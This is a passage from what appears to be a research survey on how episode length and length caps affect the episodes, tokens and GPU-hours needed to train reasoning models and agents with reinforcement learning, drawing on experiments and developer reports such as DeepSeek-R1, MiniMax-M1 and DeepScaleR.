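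On AppWorld, the score for the best of eight attempts rose from about 17% with a cap of 10 turns to about 60% with a cap of 30, then stayed level up to 60. On BFCL, it levelled off between 20 and 50 turns. Raising the cap beyond the plateau required more resources for each update without any clear gain in score. Results for the highest caps are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues also give 50 steps as the maximum length in both benchmarks.

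The average success rates after training show how much the effect depends on the task:

| Model | Benchmark | Cap of 15 turns | Cap of 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AppWorld | 21.5% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AppWorld | 56.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL | 66.9% | 60.4% (unstable) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BFCL | 68.8% | 64.1% |

The table compares scores after 200 updates for every run, not how much data each needed to reach the same score. Training with the longer cap used more tokens per update and still scored lower on BFCL. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instability when agents have more turns than they can use. Their method, which adjusts the cap during training, reportedly reached a 50% success rate on AppWorld with 28% fewer tokens.

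Two other experiments lengthened the task instead of the cap. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) used tasks that take at least 5, 10 or 15 turns to complete. PPO, an older policy-gradient method, did best at 5 turns and GRPO at 10. At 15 turns, PPO's performance collapsed and GRPO improved slowly, with agents often running to the limit of 45 turns. An evolution strategy did best at that length. It tries random changes to the model's parameters and moves towards those that earn higher rewards. Each change is scored on whole episodes, so the method doesn't need to divide a reward among actions. This fits the credit-assignment explanation, though the policy-gradient runs also differed in how randomly the model sampled its actions.

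*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) found a sharper limit in artificial planning tasks. In one setting, the starting model averaged 15% across short, medium and long tasks. GRPO on short tasks raised that average by 7 points, while GRPO on medium or long tasks lowered it slightly. After training on medium tasks, the model still solved only 0.05% of them. In another setting, the starting average was 26%, and training on long tasks raised it by 12 points. A fairly small change in the starting model seems able to raise the data needed to learn a long task from a moderate amount to a prohibitive one, as one would expect when learning depends on occasional successes.

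### What changes along with length

None of these experiments isolates length completely, because longer problems are usually harder and leave the model with more to keep track of. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) compares workflows of 4, 8 and 16 steps and states that longer ones also accumulate more and larger files and results. The experiment can't separate the effect of this buildup from that of the number of steps. It used supervised training, but the same problem arises when training with rewards. "The same amount of data" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the same number of actions or the same number of workflows. With 800 example actions at each length, the model got 200 four-step workflows but only 50 sixteen-step ones.

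Experiments that vary the cap on response length keep the task the same, but they don't fix how much of the allowance the model uses. If the average response grows by 25% when the cap doubles, the experiment has tested a 25% increase in episode length. A proper test would have to report the average length throughout training, the number of episodes, and GPU-hours, since each can rise without the others.

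Settings that suit short episodes may also be wrong for long ones. Hilton and colleagues increased their minimum batch size with the square root of the horizon, but later concluded that a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon would have made more sense. Zhang and colleagues report a single batch size and learning rate for their training runs. If long episodes produce noisier gradients, a constant batch size puts long episodes at a disadvantage that better tuning might remove. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and longer episode caps both slowed learning at first but raised the performance ceiling, so the two settings need to be tuned together.

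One correction may not suit all tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, points out that gradient noise depends on how actions within an episode relate to one another, on the baseline, and on which episodes the model produces, so the horizon alone does not determine a universal multiplier. The largest study of length caps, by Khatri and colleagues, covers mainly mathematics problems that a model answers in one turn and leaves multi-turn training and agents to future work.

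## Experiments that train on short episodes and test on long ones

If skills learned in short episodes carry over to long tasks, a developer may need only a few long episodes to train a model for those tasks. The total cost of training then rises far less than in proportion to episode length.

Researchers have tested this with several designs:

- Some train a model under one length cap and test it under a higher one.
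- Some join short problems into a chain, in which each answer feeds into the next problem, and test the model on longer chains than it trained on.
- Some raise the cap during training, which is called length staging. The model still trains on long episodes, but the short ones may reduce the number it needs.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) gives a formal definition for the first design. A model extrapolates if it scores higher with a test budget far above its training budget than with the training budget. This definition doesn't compare the trained model with the model before training. Suppose the larger budget raises the starting model's score from 30% to 40% and the trained model's from 40% to 45%. The trained model extrapolates, even though training has halved the gain from extra length from 10 points to 5.

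A model may do well on longer tests that only repeat a familiar step, but still fail at longer tasks that make new demands, such as revising a plan halfway through.

### How a small gain per step lengthens a task

Short training could greatly improve performance on long tasks because small gains in reliability accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked this out for a model that gets each step right with probability p, makes errors independently and never corrects them. Its success rate falls to s after

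ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For 50% success, ln(s) is about −0.693. If p is 99%, ln(p) is about −0.01005, so the model can complete 69 steps. Raising p to 99.5% doubles this to 138 steps, and raising it to 99.9% gives 693.

Under these assumptions, training on single steps requires generating fewer steps than training on long episodes, even when the model rarely gets a step wrong. If p is 99% and the trainer samples eight attempts at a single step, only about 8% of groups contain a failure. The trainer therefore generates about 100 steps for each group that contributes to the update, including the steps in discarded groups. Almost every group of eight 69-step episodes contributes, but each group takes about 550 steps.

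Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models keep a constant accuracy per step. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without thinking first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

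To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. When all of these were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its initial level, which shows that long contexts cause some errors on their own. When some were wrong, accuracy fell further. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this effect, in which a model that reads its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but also got worse as the share of errors increased. This is a problem for training only on short tasks, because the model will seldom see a history with many of its own mistakes.

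The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models thought before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because the software deletes their earlier thinking. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that didn't think, which gives the second explanation some support.

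The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent, 432 steps would require 99.95% accuracy per step and 2,176 steps would require 99.99%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would account for a fivefold difference in length.

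Sinha and colleagues only tested existing models, so their results show how reliability affects the length of task a model can complete, but not how much training on long episodes that reliability required. Every step in their task is the same lookup and addition. They describe success at the task as necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long tasks in the real world.

### Training on chained problems

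In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a model on chains of GSM8K questions in which each answer becomes part of the next question. The model could already solve most of these questions individually. In one example, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. The model is rewarded only for the final answer.

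The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five, and tested it on chains of up to eight. They also used the same amount of compute to train copies on only single problems or only chains of five. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of five | Trained in stages, one to five |
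|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems barely helped the model solve chains of problems. Training only on chains of five made it worse at chains that long, probably because so few of its early attempts earned a reward. The staged run nearly tripled accuracy on chains of five, but the model solved only 2% to 4% of chains longer than those it had trained on.

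Motwani and colleagues also trained on a random mixture of all five lengths, which lowered accuracy on chains of two from 35.1% to 12.7%. Chains of two made up a fifth of the mixture, so that run may have failed for reasons unrelated to length. This makes it weak evidence that the order of the stages matters.

Most of the improvement on the longest chains came before the model had trained on them. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, and then training on chains of four added less than three points. Accuracy on chains of five had reached 9.2% before that last stage, which added 0.6 points.

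Dividing the accuracy at one chain length by the accuracy at the previous length gives a success rate for the added problem, though only a rough one because the test chains differ between lengths. For the fifth problem, this rate was 53% before training, 51% after training on chains of up to four, and 52% after training on chains of five. The gain at five problems therefore seems to have come from getting the first four right more often. For the second problem, the rate rose from 42% to 47% after training on single problems, then to 65% after training on chains of two. Much of what the model learned may have been how to carry an answer from one problem to the next, which it could practise on short chains.

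This also explains why training on single problems did so little. If errors were independent, the starting model's 82.8% accuracy on single problems would give 68.5% on chains of two, about twice the observed accuracy. Motwani and colleagues conclude that better accuracy on single problems isn't enough, and that long tasks require separate skills, such as tracking intermediate results.

### How staging changes the amount of data needed

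Motwani and colleagues analysed the benefit of staging in a simplified model of a task with H steps. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the chance of completing the task times the batch size. That chance falls exponentially with H, so training directly on the full task requires a batch that grows exponentially with H. In staged training, the model masters each length before moving to the next, so it usually fails only at the newest step, and the batch has to grow only in proportion to H.

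Suppose the model starts with an 80% chance of getting each step right, and the goal is to complete the whole task half the time. Ignoring constant factors, direct training requires batches of about 87 episodes for a 20-step task and 70,000 for a 50-step task. Staged training requires batches of about 29 episodes for the 20-step task and 72 for the 50-step task.

Even so, the amount of data needed for staged training can grow much faster than under Cotra's rule. If there are H stages, each with a fixed number of updates and batches proportional to H, the total number of episodes grows as H². The episodes also get longer, so the number of steps generated grows as H³, and a task ten times as long takes about a thousand times as many steps. The analysis assumes that practice on shorter tasks never improves the skill specific to a later step, so every length needs its own stage. If later steps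 require no new skill, as the results for the fifth problem suggest, a developer can skip most of the stages.

In another experiment, they replaced some of the long chains with short ones while keeping the total number of chains the same. With a mild shift towards short chains, the model needed more training tokens but did as well as with equal numbers of each length, so short problems can make up for a shortage of long ones.

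The staged model also improved on problems that weren't chains. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on ordinary GSM8K problems. The exam has 30 problems, so the improvement is fewer than two more correct answers per attempt. On propositional logic, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Accuracy on a set of geometry problems fell slightly. The gains are better evidence of general transfer than success on longer chains of school problems. But competition problems are harder as well as longer, so the gain on them may have little to do with length.

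### Thinking beyond the token cap

A higher token cap gives a reasoning model room to try again and check its work. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether open reasoning models could use that room. On the 2025 AIME, most gained almost nothing when the cap rose from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, which was about 1.5 to 2 times their training caps.

The researchers use a simple calculation to explain when extra tokens should help. If a model fails each attempt at a problem with probability p, and attempts are independent, it fails k attempts in a row with probability p^k. At p = 80%, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but five attempts include at least one success 67% of the time. The model benefits from more attempts only if it can recognise the correct answer.

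To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on two tasks. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, so checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Models trained on Countdown with caps of about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving when the test allowed 8 to 16 times as many. In the other task, multiplying large numbers in words, the model seldom checked its work, and 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by no more than 2%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on solutions that included checks, reinforcement learning produced a model that could use extra tokens on multiplication too. Extrapolation thus depended on the model already being able to check its work when reinforcement learning began.

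The training cap also made a difference. Setlur and colleagues trained copies of a model on easy mathematics problems with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens:

- The 4,000-token run did best when the test also allowed 4,000 tokens, but it gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. The cap had penalised attempts that might have succeeded with more time, so the model learned to stop early.
- The 8,000-token run made the best use of larger test budgets.
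- The 16,000-token run scored lower at 16,000 tokens than the 8,000-token run did at the same test length. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to noisier gradients in long episodes.

In this comparison, training on short episodes gave a better result at the longer length than training on long ones, which also used more resources. The advantage may depend on the starting model and on how long each training run lasts. In the larger experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a higher cap also slowed learning at first but eventually gave a higher score.

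For their final model, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with a cap of 16,000. In tests with up to 32,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on the 2025 AIME and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. These gains combine better performance within the cap with any extrapolation beyond it. Setlur and colleagues also note that post-training for Qwen3 models allowed outputs of up to 32,000 tokens, so earlier training may have produced some of the ability that the later, shorter runs brought out.

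*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that a model trained with a low cap can outperform its starting version at that cap but fall behind it when both get more tokens. The effect appeared in three models and with two kinds of training problem, and it depended strongly on how the trainer scored episodes that ran into the cap. If such episodes count as failures, training rewards finishing early, even on problems that need more thought. Models trained this way can be more efficient, but a developer who wants them to think for longer may have to train them on long episodes.

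Length staging is supposed to avoid this by raising the cap once the model can use more tokens. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model this way to solve mathematics problems. The developers set the cap at 8,000 tokens for the first 300 updates. By then, scores had levelled off and about 10% of episodes were reaching the cap, so they raised it to 12,000. A final stage of 125 updates used only difficult problems. DeepScaleR, an open project from which Setlur and colleagues took their mathematics problems, also raised its cap in stages.

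Measuring how much staging saved requires a second run that reaches the same score with a single long cap. The possible saving is limited. If the cap rises steadily from almost zero to L, its average is L/2. With the same number of updates and episodes that fill the cap, staging uses half as many tokens as training at L throughout, but the total still grows in proportion to L. In *rStar2-Agent*, the first cap was two-thirds of the second, so it could reduce the tokens per episode by at most a third. Staging would make total tokens grow more slowly than L only if the share of training at full length shrank as tasks got longer, or if the short stages reduced the total number of episodes.

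### Raising the turn cap for agents

Too low a cap can also prevent agents from learning to use more time. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web agents with fixed caps of 5, 10 and 20 turns. With 5 turns, the agent learned quickly and then got worse, and in tests it often stopped early when it could have continued. With 20 turns, it learned more slowly, because aimless actions, such as going back or trying random links, also received credit when an episode happened to succeed. The higher cap helped on complicated sites that required exploration but made little difference on simple ones.

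They then trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with a cap that rose from 10 to 30 turns. After each round of attempts, they kept only the successful episodes and trained the model to repeat the actions in them. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, the agent succeeded 64.8% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a fixed cap of 10 turns and 45.2% for a fixed cap of 30. Before this training, the model succeeded 55.8% of the time, so training with a fixed cap of 30 made it worse.

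In a smaller test, Shen and colleagues compared two schedules for raising the cap on turns. One added a turn in each of ten rounds, and the other set the cap to 10 times the round number, up to a maximum of 30. By these formulas, the first cap reached only 20 turns, while the second reached 30 in the third round and stayed there. The faster schedule had a higher success rate, 32.25% against 29.5%. The agent seems to have needed a brief start with short episodes, then plenty of practice under the high cap.

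In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a search task. With a cap of 10 turns, the agent improved quickly, but its performance then collapsed. With a cap of 5, training was stable, but performance stopped improving at a lower level. A cap that rose in phases gave the best result. Across five environments, this schedule raised the final scores of Qwen2.5-7B by between 2 and 6.5 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, a small part of the total improvement. In SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score from 1.5% to 50.5%, and the schedule raised it further to 57%. In WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, the score with the schedule was 26%, but the size of the benefit is unclear because the paper gives the score without it as 22% in a table and 16% in the text.

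In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang and colleagues tested both types of schedule and proposed one that can lower the cap as well as raise it. After each update, their method finds the number of turns within which 90% of recent successful episodes finished, adds 10, and moves the cap a tenth of the way towards that target. If the cap is 15 turns and 90% of successes finish within 22, the target is 32 and the next cap is 16.7. The table shows the success rates in percent, with Shen and colleagues' results for comparison.

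| Benchmark and model | Fixed low cap | Fixed high cap | Cap rises in growing jumps | Cap rises linearly | Cap follows successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Gemma 3 12B | 59.1 (10 turns) | 45.2 (30 turns) | 64.8 | – | – |
| WebArena, Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 (10 turns) | 19.0 (30 turns) | 26.1 | – | – |
| AppWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5 (15 turns) | 31.1 (50 turns) | 37.3 | 36.2 | 39.5 |
| AppWorld, Qwen2.5-14B | 56.6 (15 turns) | 65.8 (50 turns) | 60.1 | 67.5 | 77.9 |
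| BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 (15 turns) | 60.4 (50 turns) | 55.8 | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 (15 turns) | 64.1 (50 turns) | 70.5 | 70.2 | 73.6 |

A rising cap did not always help. With the schedule of growing jumps, the smaller model scored lower on BFCL than with either fixed cap, and the larger model scored lower on AppWorld than with the fixed high cap. The linear schedule beat both fixed caps in all four of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, but by less than two points in two of them.

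The paper's own method, an adaptive cap on turns, had the highest average success rate in every comparison. Whether the cap started at 10 turns or 50, it settled within the range where fixed caps had given the best results. On AppWorld with the larger model, the method used 25% fewer tokens per update than the fixed high cap in the middle of training, and 11% fewer at the end than the alternative that used the most. It uses fewer tokens because it doesn't allow more turns than the agent can use. If a task requires long episodes, the successful ones will be long, and the cap will rise to match them.

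## Developers' reports on training reasoning models

Developers' reports give the number of episodes and the GPU time used to train full-size reasoning models. They are weaker evidence about the effect of episode length than controlled experiments, because each describes one successful run, and any two runs differ in model, problems and algorithm as well as length. But they can establish the orders of magnitude involved.

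### The budget of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *DeepSeek-R1*. They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 through reinforcement learning alone, without having it imitate worked solutions. The problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its thinking and answer in the required format.

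Each update used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 512 episodes. The run took 10,400 updates and about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs. That gives:

- episodes: 10,400 × 512 ≈ 5.3 million
- GPU-hours: 512 × 198 ≈ 101,000
- GPU time per episode: about 69 seconds
- cost at $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed: about $202,000, or 4 cents per episode

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The largest gains came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there.

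The number of different problems is uncertain. Guo and colleagues say the run made 1.6 passes through the training set. At 32 problems per update, 10,400 updates use 332,800 problems, which implies a set of about 208,000. But they list only about 80,000 reasoning problems, which would mean more than four passes. If both the 80,000 problems and the 1.6 passes were right, the run would have had only about 2 million episodes, at roughly 178 GPU-seconds and 10 cents each. The count of 5.3 million is more likely, since it follows directly from the stated batch size and number of updates. Either way, the run took millions of episodes that cost about 10 cents or less each.

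DeepSeek generated 8,192 episodes at a time and split them into 16 batches, one per update, so the whole run needed only 650 rounds of generation. A round took about 18 minutes on average, including the updates. At 50 tokens per second, a response of 32,768 tokens, the cap for most of the run, would take 11 minutes to generate, so a few very long responses could have accounted for much of the time per round. To speed up these long responses, DeepSeek had the model predict several tokens ahead and then check the predictions.

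### Why an early estimate came close

Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch AI estimated that this stage of training had cost about $1 million. The true figure was a fifth of that, and the estimate was as close as it was only because two much larger errors had partly cancelled out.

Epoch AI assumed 65,536 episodes per update, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, but the actual number was 512. Its estimate of the total arithmetic, 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, was therefore about a hundred times too high. It also assumed that the GPUs would run at about 23% of their peak speed, as in pretraining. At 69 GPU-seconds per episode and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per episode, they ran at little more than 1% of peak. Longer episodes late in the run and some uncounted arithmetic would raise this figure, but probably not by much. Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistically low, but the generation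 speed of Aghajohari and colleagues' much smaller model implies a similar figure, roughly 2%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained a second one, R1, in four stages. The scores on the 2024 AIME show what each stage added:

| Stage | AIME 2024 score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on thousands of examples, built from R1-Zero's solutions | 59.0% |
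| First stage of reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
| Supervised training on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| Second stage of reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

The last stage took 1,700 updates, or about 870,000 episodes if the batch size was still 512. The model gained less than two points, although this stage was also meant to make it more helpful and less harmful in general use.

Training R1 took about another 80 hours on the same 512 GPUs, or 41,000 GPU-hours. Generating the data for supervised training took 5,000 more. Together with R1-Zero, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. R1's share is small partly because R1 was first trained to imitate the kind of reasoning that R1-Zero had already learned, so the 41,000 GPU-hours alone understate the compute needed to reach R1's final score.

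The total also leaves out the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Reinforcement learning and its data therefore added about 5% to the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek's cost table also omits any failed runs and the preliminary experiments, which used a 30-billion-parameter model on older GPUs.

The choice of tasks also kept costs down. Guo and colleagues write that they used little reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long that it slowed training. R1 scored 49.2% on a set of real software-repair tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a much smaller improvement than in mathematics. The cost of 4 cents per episode comes from problems that a program can check quickly, so it would be a poor guide to the cost of tasks that take a long time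 to check.

### Longer answers and higher caps

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although neither of its rewards depended on length. Epoch AI's average of about 4,000 tokens per response covers roughly the first 8,000 updates, by the end of which responses had reached about 8,000 tokens. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the cap on response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Guo and colleagues report that both response length and performance then jumped.

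Before the change, the average response used only about a quarter of the old cap, so the cap must have affected a minority of unusually long attempts. Raising it removed their penalty for running out of tokens. Some of the improvement may also have been immediate, because attempts that the old cap would have cut off could now finish. DeepSeek did not report a comparison run that kept the old cap for the last 2,200 updates, so the change's share of the later improvement is unknown.

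Updates near the end of the run took more compute because responses were longer. If responses averaged 4,000 tokens up to the change and at least 8,000 afterwards, the model generated at least 26 billion tokens in total, more than a third of them in the last fifth of the updates.

The Chinese company MiniMax raised its cap more gradually, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025). The model has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active for each token, and uses linear attention in seven of every eight layers. The company estimates that generating 100,000 tokens takes about a quarter of the arithmetic that DeepSeek-R1 would need. MiniMax first trained the model with a cap of 40,000 tokens, then raised the cap to 48,000, 56,000, 64,000, 72,000 and finally 80,000. It made each increase when the model's outputs had become stable and the longest 1% of responses were close to the current cap.

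MiniMax released both the 40,000-token version and the final one, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Test | Cap of 40,000 tokens | Cap of 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| TAU-bench retail (customer service with tools) | 67.8% | 63.5% |

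Most scores rose by less than three points. The 2.7-point gain on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, is less than one extra problem solved. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the final version also had more training, harder problems and twice as many tokens to use in the tests. MiniMax had removed problems that the 40,000-token version solved easily, and cut back on artificial logic problems because they made long training runs unstable.

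The longer caps also caused a new kind of failure, in which the ends of long responses turned into garbled text late in training at each cap. MiniMax traced this to unsuccessful responses, which grew faster than successful ones and reached the cap sooner. The final parts of long responses therefore came mostly from failures, and the updates strongly reduced the probability of whatever the model had written there. In response, MiniMax changed how it weighted long and short responses, limited the size of updates, and stopped any response in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 99%, a sign that the model was repeating itself. The simple formulas leave out this drawback of length. Because the problem comes from the imbalance between long failures and shorter successes, generating more episodes of the same kind would not necessarily solve it.

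In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) allowed even longer episodes, with a training window of 128,000 tokens. They used partial rollouts, so a long episode could continue across several updates. The model scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, almost the same as R1-Zero, which had half the final cap, and less than MiniMax-M1, which had a cap of 40,000. The cap is therefore a poor predictor of the score when the models and their training data differ.

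### Budgets side by side

MiniMax trained M1 for three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, at a rental cost of $534,700. R1-Zero took about two-fifths as many GPU-hours. MiniMax doesn't divide the total between the 40,000-token stage and the later ones, so the cost of doubling the cap is unknown.

As with DeepSeek, the budget leaves out much of the preparation. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax continued the model's pretraining on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, mathematics, code, books and other material related to reasoning. At 6 FLOP per active parameter and token, this took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two-thirds of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. It probably cost several times as much as the reinforcement learning. If a developer spent more on such preparation and then needed fewer episodes, the reported cost of reinforcement learning would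 fall without any change in episode length.

Developers described some smaller runs from 2026 in enough detail for a comparison. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes training three Qwen3 models to answer questions about long documents, which is called *long-context* training. Prompts could be up to 64,000 tokens long, and responses up to 16,000. Each update used 128 prompts, with eight attempts at each. The table compares these runs, which used H100 GPUs, with those of DeepSeek and MiniMax.

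| Run | Length cap (tokens) | Prompts | Updates | Episodes | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per episode | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 32,768, then 65,536 | 80,000 or 208,000 | 10,400 | 5.3 million | 101,000 | 69 | 15.6% to 77.9% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 40,000, rising to 80,000 | about 160,000 | – | – | 258,000 | – | 86.0% at the end |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 16,000 | up to 12,800 | 100 | 102,400 | 352 | 12 | – |
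| Qwen3-8B | 16,000 | up to 12,800 | 100 | 102,400 | 800 | 28 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 16,000 | up to 6,400 | 50 | 51,200 | 448 | 32 | – |

The largest budget in the table is more than 700 times the smallest, but the largest cap is only five times the smallest. Most of the difference in budget comes from the number of episodes. R1-Zero used about 127 times as many GPU-hours as the Qwen3-8B run, with 52 times as many episodes and about 2.4 times as much GPU time per episode. R1-Zero was trained to reason at length starting from a base model, while the Qwen3 models could already reason and only had to get better at one kind of task. The budget seems to depend far more on what a model has to learn and what it can already do than on the cap.

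Differences in GPU time per episode are also hard to attribute to length. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model, but its episodes took slightly more GPU time. It ran on 32 GPUs instead of 16, and the models may have generated responses of different lengths. The GPUs also processed the documents, so response length accounts for only part of the GPU time.

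### Length as a result of training

Average answer length depends on what the model learns, and several training choices that seem unrelated to length can make answers longer or shorter.

The training algorithm can also affect response length. PPO and GRPO often include a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. Guo and colleagues note that PPO usually applies this penalty at every token as part of the reward, so longer responses accumulate larger penalties, which may stop responses from growing. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate term outside the reward. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 updates, which let R1-Zero move far from its starting point. With PPO and a fixed reference model, training on the same problems might have produced a model with much shorter answers.

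Algorithms such as GRPO limit how much one round of training can change a token's probability. In MiniMax's early experiments, this limit excluded rare words such as "However" and "Wait" from updates. These words often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach, and long chains of thought failed to develop. MiniMax's own algorithm, CISPO, limits the weight of each token's contribution but keeps every token in the update. In a test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's score on the 2024 AIME with half as many updates. The choice of algorithm alone could therefore explain a twofold difference in updates between two developers' reports.

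Rewards can also encourage unnecessary length. MiniMax used other models to judge answers that a program couldn't check, and found that these judges preferred longer answers even when the reasoning was no better. During training, it monitored whether answers were getting longer without succeeding more often, and recalibrated the judges whenever this happened. Du and colleagues also saw responses get longer during training, and added a length penalty.

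When shorter answers earn a higher reward, raising the token cap need not make the average answer much longer. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for robots that its developers trained on the same small dataset with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Because the reward favoured brevity, answers became shorter under all three caps. The 4,000-token cap clearly hurt performance on complex reasoning, while the 16,000-token cap gave better results with only moderately longer answers. All three runs had nearly levelled off after about 40 updates, so quadrupling the cap did not noticeably increase the number of updates needed. However, the runs levelled off at different scores, and the episodes were far less than four times as long.

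Training can shorten answers even when such a reward isn't the obvious cause. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports tests on a collection of reasoning exercises with responses capped at 32,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was higher and its average response had fallen from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Almost all of that drop came from a fall in the share of responses that ran into the cap, from 22.55% to 6.54%. If each of those responses used the full 32,000 tokens, the others averaged about 6,000 tokens both before and after training. The model had mainly learned to avoid getting stuck, rather than to solve problems in fewer steps. A plot of training cost against average length would make this run appear to have moved to shorter tasks, although the tasks didn't change.

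## Open replications and their budgets

DeepSeek released R1 without its full training recipe, so academic groups and smaller companies tried to reproduce the result openly. Several published the problems they trained on, their settings and their hardware, so readers can count episodes and GPU-hours, and separate the compute used for reinforcement learning from the compute used to train the starting model.

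### DeepScaleR's three caps

DeepScaleR is a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who released it in 2025, started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They used about 40,000 competition problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The project's model page, Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, gives the settings for each length cap:

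| Cap (tokens) | Updates | Episodes per update | Total episodes | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,040 | 1,024 | 1.06 million | 22.9% to 33% |
| 16,000 | 480 | 2,048 | 0.98 million | 33% to 38% |
| 24,000 | fewer than 200 | 2,048 | less than 0.41 million | 38% to 43% |

(The page also gives 43% as the score at the end of the second stage, but *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the page for a later model from the same project, gives 38%.)

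The whole run took 3,800 GPU-hours on A100s, an older type of Nvidia GPU, and cost $4,500. With 2.0 to 2.5 million episodes, that is about 6 GPU-seconds and 0.2 cents per episode.

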